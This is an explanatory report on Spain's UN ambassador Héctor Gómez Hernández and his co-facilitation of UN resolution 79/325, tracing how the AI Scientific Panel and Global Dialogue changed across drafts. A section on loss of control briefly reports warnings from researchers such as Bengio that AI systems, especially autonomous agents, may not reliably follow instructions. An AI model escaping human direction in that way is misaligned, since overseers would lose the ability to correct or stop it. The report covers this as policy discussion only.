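# Héctor Gómez Hernández and the UN resolution that created the AI Scientific Panel

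## Who is Héctor Gómez Hernández, and what job did the UN give Spain and Costa Rica?

Héctor Gómez Hernández is a Spanish Socialist politician who has been Spain's ambassador to the United Nations in New York (formally, its Permanent Representative) since December 2023. In 2025 he and Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, ran the negotiations on General Assembly resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess existing research for the UN. It also created the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss how to govern AI.

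Gómez is an ambassador, not an AI researcher or regulator. He matters to AI governance because he and his fellow ambassador Chan drafted the resolution, then revised it five times. It sets out how the panel's 40 experts are appointed and to whom they report. The Assembly has since appointed the experts, who will write annual reports on the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

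### A party politician in a diplomat's post

Gómez comes from Santa Cruz de Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, and has degrees in labour sciences, law and tourism management. He sat on the town council of Guía de Isora, in Tenerife, and then in the regional parliament from 23 June 2015 until he resigned on 30 June 2018, according to the parliament's record, *Excmo. Sr. Héctor Gómez Hernández*. That year he became director general of Turespaña, the government agency that promotes Spain to foreign tourists, and ran it until 2019.

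Gómez first worked in foreign affairs for his party, the Socialists (PSOE), which put him in charge of international relations in June 2017. His office dealt with foreign embassies in Madrid. The Diplomat in Spain (2017) called his appointment one of the surprises of the new party leadership and noted that he had no experience of diplomacy or foreign policy. He held the post until 2021, according to a later profile in The Diplomat in Spain.

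In May 2019 he entered the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's national parliament. Two official biographies, *Permanent Representative* (2023) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the UN's *New Permanent Representative of Spain Presents Credentials*, mistakenly say he won a seat in the "Regional Legislature" at the 2019 general election. Spanish general elections fill the national parliament, and *Mr Héctor Gómez Hernández*, from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), lists him as a deputy in Congress. He represented Spain in PACE, whose members come from national parliaments, from 30 September 2019 to 23 January 2022. In Congress he was spokesman on the foreign affairs committee, then from 2021 spokesman for the whole Socialist group, and after that chairman of the constitutional committee.

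Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez chose Gómez as minister of industry, trade and tourism in March 2023, after Reyes Maroto resigned from the post to run for mayor of Madrid (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez announces changes in the Health and Industry, Trade and Tourism*, 2023). The king signed the appointment on 27 March (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 202/2023, de 27 de marzo*, 2023). Gómez served until November, a little under eight months. AI policy belonged at the time to the ministry for economic affairs and digital transformation, and none of the posts in his official biography focused on AI.

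Within weeks, the government appointed him ambassador to the UN in New York. The appointment was made on 5 December 2023 and took effect the next day, under the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1023/2023, de 5 de diciembre* (2023). Eduardo González reported in The Diplomat in Spain that Gómez was the first politician from outside the diplomatic service to hold the post since Spain's return to democracy. It had been vacant since June, when the previous ambassador left to run for parliament. González saw the choice as part of a habit of Sánchez's governments, which had already sent several former ministers to embassies. Gómez had been at the UN for only eleven months when he was given the AI negotiation, and he was still ambassador in September 2026.

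### What states had promised in the Global Digital Compact

A scientific panel and a global dialogue were among the recommendations of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Neither was Gómez's or Chan's idea. States then included both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The General Assembly adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote on 22 September 2024, according to the library record of its *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the countries that had proposed a last-minute amendment, Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported.

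The Compact contains two short commitments on AI institutions, which Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) copied into their first letter to the other ambassadors. The first is to establish, within the UN, a multidisciplinary and independent scientific panel with "balanced geographic representation". The panel would promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and it should draw on existing national, regional and international work. The second is to start a dialogue on AI governance, also within the UN, with governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The dialogue would take place "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings" rather than at a new stand-alone summit.

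Those few lines give the Panel the job of assessment, but no power to regulate, inspect or license anything. Official publicity blurred this distinction from the start. In January 2025, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the creation of the Panel as a way for the international community to promote AI regulation, in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). The Compact supports, at most, the claim that governments might regulate better if they had a shared account of the evidence.

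States also had to decide how large the Panel would be. A dozen people can write a report quickly, but it is hard to cover every region and discipline with so few. States had not agreed on who would choose the members either. Governments might nominate them, or the Secretary-General might pick them on scientific merit. The two commitments also don't specify what the Panel would publish or how often, whether it could recommend policies, or whether its work would go to the Assembly, the Secretary-General or the Dialogue. For the Dialogue, states had yet to decide which conferences it would be attached to, and whether it would end in a negotiated declaration or just a summary by the chair.

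Funding was another issue. According to the handbook on the Assembly from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, if a draft resolution requires spending that the UN budget does not yet cover, the UN Secretariat prepares a statement of the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee has to consider the draft before the full Assembly can adopt it. Drafters sometimes write "within available resources" to avoid that step, but a new body may then have to start work without its own budget.

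### The appointment of 8 November 2024

On 8 November 2024, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, then President of the General Assembly, appointed Chan and Gómez as co-facilitators, the two ambassadors who run a negotiation and draft its text. The UN's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session* describes their task as identifying the "terms of reference and modalities" of the two bodies. Terms of reference set out what a body is for and what it may do. Modalities are the practical arrangements for membership, meetings, staff and money. Together they cover nearly everything the Compact had left open. The Spanish ministry expected the Assembly to adopt the result during the same session, which closed in September 2025, so the pair had about ten months.

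Most Assembly resolutions start with a sponsor, a country that writes a draft and looks for support. The Swiss handbook describes a different process for when the Assembly has asked its President to lead the consultations. The President appoints one or more ambassadors as facilitators, and they hold informal meetings, which can't take decisions, until they have a text that everyone can accept. The President can then submit that text in the President's own name. If there is no such text, the Assembly adopts a procedural decision instead, sometimes with a request to try again at a later session. Chan and Gómez therefore could not impose anything, but they did decide what the draft said when the 193 countries began to argue over it. That gave them real influence, though it is hard to measure.

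Chan and Gómez opened the process on 17 January 2025 with a three-hour meeting, where delegations said in general terms what they wanted. In a letter dated 29 January (UN, 2025), they asked governments for their views ahead of a full day of talks on 19 February, and added a session for outside groups on 18 February. Those groups could also send written comments through an online form during the first two weeks of February, according to eTrade for all's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. On 28 February the co-facilitators issued an "elements paper", an outline of the main provisions without the legal wording, and states discussed it on 14 March. The zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, followed on 19 March, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. After that, objections repeatedly led to compromise wording and a new draft.

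Diplomats call wording from an earlier resolution "agreed language", and they tend to fall back on it when they cannot settle on anything new. It carries more weight, according to the Swiss handbook, if the earlier resolution passed by consensus. The Compact had passed that way, so a delegation that disliked a new idea could always ask to return to the Compact's exact words, which limited how far any draft could depart from them.

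A co-facilitator's official statements should be neutral, because a co-facilitator acts for the President of the Assembly on behalf of the whole membership. An ambassador normally speaks for a government, and *About us*, a page from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "Defending the Spanish position" among the duties of the mission that Gómez heads. If delegations had suspected that the draft was a Spanish wish list, they would have treated it as another national proposal, which would have defeated the purpose of the process. Gómez also shared the role, so the joint letters had to suit both co-facilitators. They therefore reveal little about his own views on AI, and the speeches he has given for Spain are a better source.

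Yang followed a custom in choosing one European and one Latin American ambassador. *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (UN General Assembly, 2023), resolution 77/335, "encourages" the Assembly's President to "continue the practice" of appointing one representative from a developed country and one from a developing country whenever there are two posts to fill, though the President could decline. The resolution more emphatically requests equal numbers of women and men across all such appointments. Baerbock (2025), Yang's successor, repeated both aims but acknowledged that parity was difficult because women held about a fifth of the ambassadorships in New York.

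Presidents do keep to the pairing. The UN's list for the 2024–25 session pairs Sweden with Zambia for the Compact, Germany with Namibia for the Pact, and Belgium with Morocco for a summit on social development. The categories are loose, however. Costa Rica counted as the developing country in its pair even though it had joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2021. The resolution does not give a reason for the practice, but the likely one is trust, since each side has someone in charge it can complain to and neither can easily say that the other wrote the text.

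### How the Assembly reaches agreement

Developing countries negotiate at the UN mainly through the G77, which has more than 130 members and speaks jointly with China. The country in the chair makes statements for all of them, and in formal debates these come before statements by individual countries. Members then often add their own emphasis. In the talks on the Compact, for instance, Uganda spoke for the group, and Bangladesh backed Uganda's statement before focusing on the digital divide and the needs of the poorest countries, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. This simplifies a co-facilitator's work, because one conversation can settle the position of two thirds of the UN's members. But that position is slow to change, because the group must first agree internally.

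The Assembly usually adopts what comes out of such talks without a vote. WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) reports that 72% of resolutions passed this way in the latest session it covers. Adoption without a vote, or by consensus, is the default for every draft, and the Assembly votes only if a country asks it to. The Swiss handbook distinguishes consensus from unanimity, where every country present votes the same way. Consensus is weaker because a government that dislikes a resolution can let it pass and then state its reservations. The lack of a vote therefore shows little more than that no country asked for one.

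Before a text gets that far, it usually goes through a silence procedure. Delegates who have reached a tentative deal often still need approval from their capitals, so the draft goes out with a deadline. If no country objects in time, the draft counts as agreed. An objection, which diplomats call breaking silence, reopens the negotiations. This puts the burden on objectors, who have to act visibly, while a lukewarm government can let the draft pass by doing nothing.

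Silence normally only ends the negotiation, and the Assembly formally adopts the text later in a public meeting. But in the spring of 2020, when meetings were suspended because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Assembly allowed itself to take decisions by silence. The President would circulate a draft to all members and allow at least 72 hours for objections, according to IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic*. A country could still ask for a vote, and the President could hold one once it was clear that consensus could not be reached, according to the UN's *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote (excluding elections)* (2020).

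The G77 and China have more than enough votes for the simple majority that carries most Assembly resolutions, but they have reasons to put up with all this. Resolutions do not bind governments, except on payments to the UN budget, and budget questions need a two-thirds majority. A scientific panel on AI also depends on the goodwill of the countries where the leading AI companies and laboratories are, which the bloc cannot obtain by outvoting them.

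## How did the resolution change between the first draft and its adoption?

The first full draft of the resolution, in March 2025, would have created a scientific panel of 60 people in two committees. After five revisions (Rev1 to Rev5), the Assembly adopted a version in August that created a single panel of 40 with a narrower job. Much of the rewriting was about who would choose the experts and whether governments would have to negotiate a text on AI governance after their annual Dialogue.

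| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | Nothing specified |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 | Nothing; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Rev1, 15 May | An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 | A declaration |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list, Assembly appoints | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
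| Rev3, 24 June | Secretary-General proposes a list, Assembly appoints | A separate Assembly resolution |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in Rev3, but without "due consideration" for states' nominees | A declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in Rev4, but with "due consideration" restored | "Common understandings" |

### Who picks the experts

The G77 and China wanted governments at the centre of both bodies. At the first meeting, on 17 January, Iraq, speaking for the group, called for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation" (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). On 19 February the G77 proposed modelling the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would contribute through working groups.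 In the IPCC, governments also approve the main summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later.

Chan and Gómez did not use this model. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they outlined a panel of independent experts chosen on scientific merit, with a selection committee overseeing the process. On 14 March the G77 said it "strongly rejects" such a committee.

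The zero draft came five days later and gave each side something. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. The elected committee would have less power. The experts would define the research areas, set up working groups and oversee every report, while the elected members would only "contribute", according to the draft paragraphs that the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced in ICC (2025).

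Business groups and civil society both worried about political interference. The ICC liked the small Expert Committee because it could keep up with the technology. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) wanted company representatives on the Panel and safeguards against political interference in its reports. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three academics and policy specialists objected to the "government-centric approach" and feared that the Advisory Committee could "mediate or neutralise the substance" of the Panel's work.

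States went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). Rev1 then merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and shifted the argument to who would appoint the people selecting its members. A 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would pick the experts. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect the other half from states' nominees, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to the G77's idea of a standing government body above the scientists.

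Less than three weeks later, rev2 dropped both the Plenary and the appointment committee. Under the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (rev2), the Secretary-General would hold an open call for candidates and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, which the Assembly would appoint. "Closed" presumably meant that states could accept or refuse the list but not swap names on it. The Secretary-General would also have to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and to "other nominations".

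That basic procedure stayed the same, but the conditions kept changing. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (rev3) removed the word "closed", barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. Rev4 of the same document applied the limit to people with the same affiliation instead, so three experts from one country would have been acceptable if they worked in different places. It also replaced the "due consideration" clause with one under which the Secretary-General would take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

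The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the official text of resolution 79/325, contains the final rules and allows no more than two Panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. It restores "due consideration" only for nominations from member states, without the earlier reference to "other nominations". Governments therefore gained a little compared with Rev4, and they gained a preference over other nominators that Rev2 and Rev3 had not given them. But the Secretary-General only has to consider their nominees and could leave any of them off the list.

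### What the experts may write

The elements paper had given the Panel a broader and more forward-looking job. Besides making regular assessments, the experts were to do "horizon scanning" (looking for important developments before they arrive), give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies, and start their own research on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI.

The zero draft already omitted horizon scanning and early warnings, and referred more vaguely to "timely and adaptive outputs". The Panel's tasks in that draft still included identifying biases in AI models and assessing the technology's capabilities. By Rev1, its main task was to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and capabilities were no longer listed.

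Business groups got much of what they wanted. The ICC had asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research and had questioned what "model biases" meant. CCIA had also wanted the Panel to build on existing work. But the Panel was already meant to draw on existing work under the Compact, so lobbying may have had little to do with the change. The G77 had asked in February for the Panel to be able to commission studies, particularly where developing countries lacked evidence, but did not get this.

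Under the adopted text, the Panel publishes its assessments in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", plus thematic briefs if the experts think them necessary. The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in Rev2, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It roughly means that the experts can, for example, describe the evidence on how a licensing scheme for AI models would work, but should not tell governments to adopt one.

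The Panel could still put an early warning in a thematic brief, but the resolution treats the briefs as part of the annual report and doesn't make clear whether the Panel can publish one separately when something urgent comes up. It also doesn't require the Panel to look ahead. AI can change a great deal in a year, so this was a substantial loss from the original plan.

Under the resolution, governments can comment on the Panel's work but cannot approve or amend its reports, a major difference from the IPCC. The Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly and hear states' views up to twice a year, whereas Rev2 had allowed only one such session. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They elect up to three vice-chairs and a pair of co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also form working groups and consult outside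 experts informally.

The adopted resolution is less generous with staff and money than the zero draft. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat, drawing on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. From Rev2 onwards, the text no longer named these three bodies, and the Secretary-General only had to "facilitate" support "within existing resources". The adopted text keeps that limit and provides no new UN money for either the Panel or the Dialogue. It also does not mention paying the experts.

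The resolution encourages voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector, so AI companies could help pay for a panel that assesses their products. Since Rev3, the text has said that contributions are to be made public, which meets the G77's request in March for transparent funding.

### Conflicts of interest and military AI

The rule on conflicts of interest was weakened and then restored. Under the zero draft, candidates "shall provide full disclosure" of financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. Rev2 "encourages" disclosure. Rev3 "requires" it, and the adopted text keeps that word.

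The final rule is stronger than the zero draft in one respect, because members must keep disclosing conflicts after their appointment. ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories had asked for this in April, and Rev2 included it, but only as encouragement. Rev2 also covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but Rev3 cut those adjectives. The resolution does not specify who checks the declarations, whether the public can see them or what happens to a member who has a serious conflict.

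The exclusion of military AI widened with each draft from Rev2 to Rev4. The zero draft's preamble, as CCIA reproduced it, did not mention the military. Rev2 noted that the Compact's commitments applied to "the non-military domain". Rev3 said that the resolution itself did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. Rev4 extended this exclusion to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that version.

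The last change matters most in practice. Under Rev3, the experts might have argued that a report on military AI was their own scientific work and not part of the resolution. The adopted wording rules out that argument. It is less clear what they should do about dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military applications), such as software that identifies people in video footage. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that works on digital policy, had warned that even the milder wording in Rev2 might exclude many such systems.

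### What the Dialogue should lead to

The argument over the Dialogue was whether its two days of discussion should end in a text negotiated by governments. The G77 wanted policy recommendations, "shared governance frameworks", and a separate track for governments only. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories opposed negotiated outcomes, which they thought would duplicate other UN work on regulating AI. The ICC wanted to keep the outcome non-binding so that participants could exchange experience instead of negotiating wording.

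The zero draft provided only for a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly would appoint. Rev1 added a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. Rev2 replaced the declaration with a "substantive chapter" in the high-level review of the Compact, which the Assembly is to hold during its 82nd session, starting in September 2027. Rev3 replaced the chapter with a full resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before that review, with two new co-facilitators running the consultations. This was contentious, according to CADE.

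Rev4 went back to a declaration, which would be drafted through "intergovernmental negotiations" and open to endorsement by companies, civil society and other stakeholders. The adopted resolution does not include the declaration. Instead, under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Compact.

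CADE called the change to the expected outcome the most significant one from Rev4. Governments are still supposed to agree on something, but no longer on a declaration or a resolution, and a page of general principles might be enough. This is vaguer than the G77 had asked for. Civil society groups avoided a formal declaration, but the consultations will be between governments, and other stakeholders can only make "contributions".

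The Dialogue's location was also a compromise. The G77 had argued in March that an annual Dialogue should not move around, because that would make it harder for developing countries to take part. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories preferred Geneva to New York because of the risks to activists from developing countries. Under the resolution, the Dialogue alternates between the two cities, meeting in Geneva in 2026 alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit and in New York in 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The zero draft had scheduled the first Dialogue for September 2025, but that became an informal launch meeting.

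### The objections to Rev2 and the missed deadline in July

Chan and Gómez hoped that Rev2 would be close to the final text. In their covering letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said that Rev2 contained "bridging proposals" on the points of disagreement and that they intended to start a silence procedure soon after a meeting on 11 June. Instead, the draft drew objections from both directions.

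Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June, called the draft "a clear regression" from Rev1. The organisation criticised the loss of the Independent Appointment Committee and the limiting of stakeholders' role to one part of the Dialogue. It also wanted links to the UN's human rights office and to the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records. But it overstated its case when it described the new appointment process as "purely state-led", because states could appoint experts only from the Secretary-General's list, after a call open to anyone.

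Global Partners Digital also reported that the G77 and China had said they could not support the draft. Their complaint was almost the opposite, as they wanted governments to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI policies and laws. A change to the role of governments that satisfied one critic would have made the draft less acceptable to the other.

Most of the changes in Rev3 responded to the G77, mainly on development. Rev3 restored the Compact's phrase "balanced geographic representation" and added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help countries build AI skills and capacity. It also expanded the Dialogue's topics to include access to high-performance computing (the expensive hardware needed to train and run large AI models), open-source software and open AI models. All of these changes stayed in the final text. The G77 did not get its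 government plenary, its elected bureau or a separate government track in the Dialogue.

Global Partners Digital got less of what it asked for. The disclosure rule became mandatory again, and Rev4 specified that the Secretary-General must publish the criteria-based call for candidates. But stakeholders gained no role in choosing the experts, and the adopted text does not mention the UN human rights office or the Universal Periodic Review. It does list human rights among the Dialogue's topics, as Rev2 had.

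On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out Rev4, called it the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. But a fifth revision followed, in a file dated 1 August that appears alongside the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The UN's published letters and drafts do not show who objected to Rev4.

The later changes do not show who objected either. Developing countries had reason to want "due consideration" for states' nominees restored, while the weaker paragraph 8 suited governments that did not want to negotiate a declaration. More than one delegation may have objected, or one may have objected and others used the chance to reopen their own points.

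### The adoption on 26 August

The President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, submitted the draft, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 18 August. Some commentary wrongly names the United States as the sponsor. The mistake may come from an earlier AI resolution, 78/265 of March 2024, which the United States sponsored and which resolution 79/325 cites in its preamble.

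The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. In the G77 and China's statement at the adoption, Iraq thanked Chan and Gómez for their "steady guidance" and Kenya for representing the group in the talks. Iraq also said that the group's flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". The first of those priorities was capacity-building, and the others were a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework.

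The group had opposed any high-level review of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text softened the provision for one. The zero draft said that both "shall be reviewed" during the review of the Compact. The adopted text says that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference at that time. It sets no end date for either body, but does not guarantee that they will continue.

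Speaking for the European Union, Denmark said the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remains relevant to fast-changing technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue, both EU priorities throughout. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which was not a neutral judge, called the leadership of Gómez and Chan "key" to the consensus.

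The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, although at the same meeting it forced a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text. It asked for a recorded vote on the AI Panel only when the Assembly came to appoint the 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

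## What has Gómez said about AI and how it should be governed?

Gómez has said little about AI in public under his own name, and most of it comes from one magazine interview, Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*. The letters he and Chan sent to other ambassadors during the negotiations are mainly about drafts and deadlines, since both had to stay neutral. Spain's prime minister and digital minister have made stronger statements, which are easy to mistake for Gómez's because he represents the same government.

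The interview took place at the Spanish mission in New York around June 2025, when the draft resolution already provided for a panel of 40. Envoy prematurely presented the two ambassadors as having finished their task. The Assembly did not adopt the text until late August.

### The Envoy interview

"AI is going so fast," Gómez said, but he did not predict where it would lead. He thought it could be "an extraordinary contribution toward building a better society". On regulation, he said the concern was to find "the right balance for a harmonized and equitable global development" that respected human rights. Almost any government at the UN could agree with that. He did not explain what had to be balanced or mention any specific law, such as the EU's AI Act, which applies in Spain. Some of the phrasing reads like a translation from Spanish, so individual words are weak evidence of what he meant.

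He was more definite about who should organise the talks. Many countries were holding AI summits, but in his view the world could not "depend on the initiative of a company, a university, or a country" to host them. It needed "an organized framework for action", which the UN could provide. The argument has some force, because the host of a summit decides who comes and what they discuss, and the next host may drop the subject. By contrast, every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, and resolution 79/325 makes the Dialogue a yearly event.

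On 10 and 11 February 2025, Gómez and Chan attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Gómez held meetings and joined a workshop on global AI governance, according to *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (2025), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They then went to Geneva to brief national delegates and UN agencies, alongside the heads of the ITU and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The ministry's account describes how Gómez prepared for the consultations a week later, but it doesn't quote him and isn't evidence of his views.

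Even under the UN framework, the Panel still depends on individual countries. The resolution gave it no new UN money. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez*, Sánchez (2025) announced that Spain had voluntarily contributed €3 million and offered to host the Panel's first meeting. The experts met in Madrid in April 2026. Two months later, their co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, asked governments to keep paying for such meetings, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

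Gómez wanted "the best minds" on the Panel. He said that the "protagonists of each sector" would "identify the weaknesses of the multilateral system" and of the relationship between the public and private sectors, and "commit to multilateralism". This was not quite the job in the draft, which by then asked the experts mainly to synthesise existing research on AI. Looking for flaws in the UN system is a different task, and commitment to multilateralism is a political position that independent scientists need not hold. Gómez may have been speaking loosely, or describing the Panel and the Dialogue together.

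Envoy paraphrases Gómez as saying that it would be possible to "determine whether there should be regulation" only after this work. If the paraphrase is accurate, he either had not decided in favour of global rules or did not think it was his place to say so.

Waiting for the experts is harder to defend for AI than for a subject that moves slowly. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for the results. Governments will therefore sometimes have to act on weak evidence, and may prove too cautious or not cautious enough. Gómez's remark about speed supports Bengio's point.

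### Loss of control

In the Envoy article, it was the journalist, not Gómez, who wrote that the world could face "a superhuman intelligence running wild among us" by September 2025. Most of the other warnings come from well-known AI researchers speaking elsewhere. At a UN meeting in Montreal, Bengio compared AI development to driving into fog, and Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub in an interview with CBS. Stuart Russell asked in a documentary how people could keep power over something much more powerful than themselves. The article does not report what Gómez thought of these warnings.

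Gómez has made no known public statement about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or about alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This does not show that he dismisses either problem. He is not a specialist, and while running the negotiations he had good reason to avoid a subject that divides experts.

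At the June 2026 UN briefing, Russia asked how to ensure human oversight when AI models help to create the next generation of models. Algeria mentioned experts' warnings about systems becoming too powerful and autonomous. Bengio replied that scientists do not yet know how to make sure AI systems follow instructions. He thought this mattered more for agents, which do long stretches of work alone, than for chatbots, where a person reads each reply.

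Spain did not speak at that meeting. The EU spoke on behalf of Spain and its other members, and suggested thematic briefs on nine subjects. These included children, cybersecurity and malicious use of AI, but not control of AI systems. Costa Rica recalled its work with Spain on the resolution. Most of its statement was about development and inequality, so its line that AI "must enhance human capacities, not subjugate them" is probably not about loss of control, though it sounds like it.

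### Statements by the Spanish government

Spain's statement of 12 February 2026, made after the Assembly voted to appoint the 40 experts, is the hardest to attribute. The speaker, who also spoke for Costa Rica, said AI created an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". He added that "AI will redefine the future of humanity", and that the Panel and the Dialogue existed to ensure that this change promoted "the well-being of all".

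Gómez probably gave this speech himself, because he was ambassador and one of the two people who had run the negotiations. But the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) identifies the speaker only as "the representative of Spain", and the United Nations' *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026) has no transcript of the meeting. Other diplomats at a mission can speak in the ambassador's place, so it is safer to treat the speech as the joint position of the two countries.

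The speaker credited the best-known line in the statement, "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable", to the prime minister, so it is not Gómez's own. Sánchez had used a version of it in New York on 25 September 2025, at the launch of the Dialogue, and went on to say that such a powerful technology could not be left to private interests or authoritarian regimes. By "ungovernable" he therefore seems to have meant that governments might lose their say over AI, rather than that AI systems might escape human control.

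Sánchez was much more specific about harms than Gómez had been. He mentioned job losses, a widening gap between countries, disinformation, mass surveillance and AI's energy use. He also mentioned autonomous weapons, although the resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies.

Sánchez cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a precedent for UN action and said no country had used nuclear weapons against another since then. The comparison is weak, because no country had used them between 1945 and 1957 either. The agency also has inspectors, while the Panel can only assess research.

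The government's tone towards technology companies was even sharper a year later. On 22 September 2026 Sánchez called for a global alliance for responsible AI to counter "tecnoligarcas", or tech oligarchs (Mosos Franco, 2026, *Sánchez reclama una alianza global para una IA responsable*). Gómez does not appear to have used the term, and in the Envoy interview he described the companies as willing participants.

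Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, has also spoken for Spain on AI governance. In May 2026, at the launch of a UN laboratory on AI governance in Valencia, he called for action now so that such governance would not become "a mere wish", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (2026). Europa Press' *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026) announced that López would take part in the first Dialogue in July. Ministers tend to take the occasions that attract the most attention, which may help explain why there are so few speeches by Gómez.

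Announcements from Gómez's mission don't reliably reflect his views either. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised that the Panel would enable countries to "anticipate emerging challenges". But Gómez knew that horizon scanning had been cut from the drafts months earlier.

As ambassador, Gómez has to defend the government's positions, which may also change. By 5 December 2026, Sánchez had resigned and the Socialists were discussing when to choose a new leader, according to Diario de Avisos' *Torres, tras la dimisión de Sánchez* (2026).

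### Do the big technology companies agree on the need for governance?

Gómez told Envoy that the big technology companies took part in the consultations and agreed that AI needed governance. "They understand that work must move in a common direction," he said. The article names Google and Microsoft among the participants. But taking part requires little of a company, and it may do so mainly to limit what the consultations produce.

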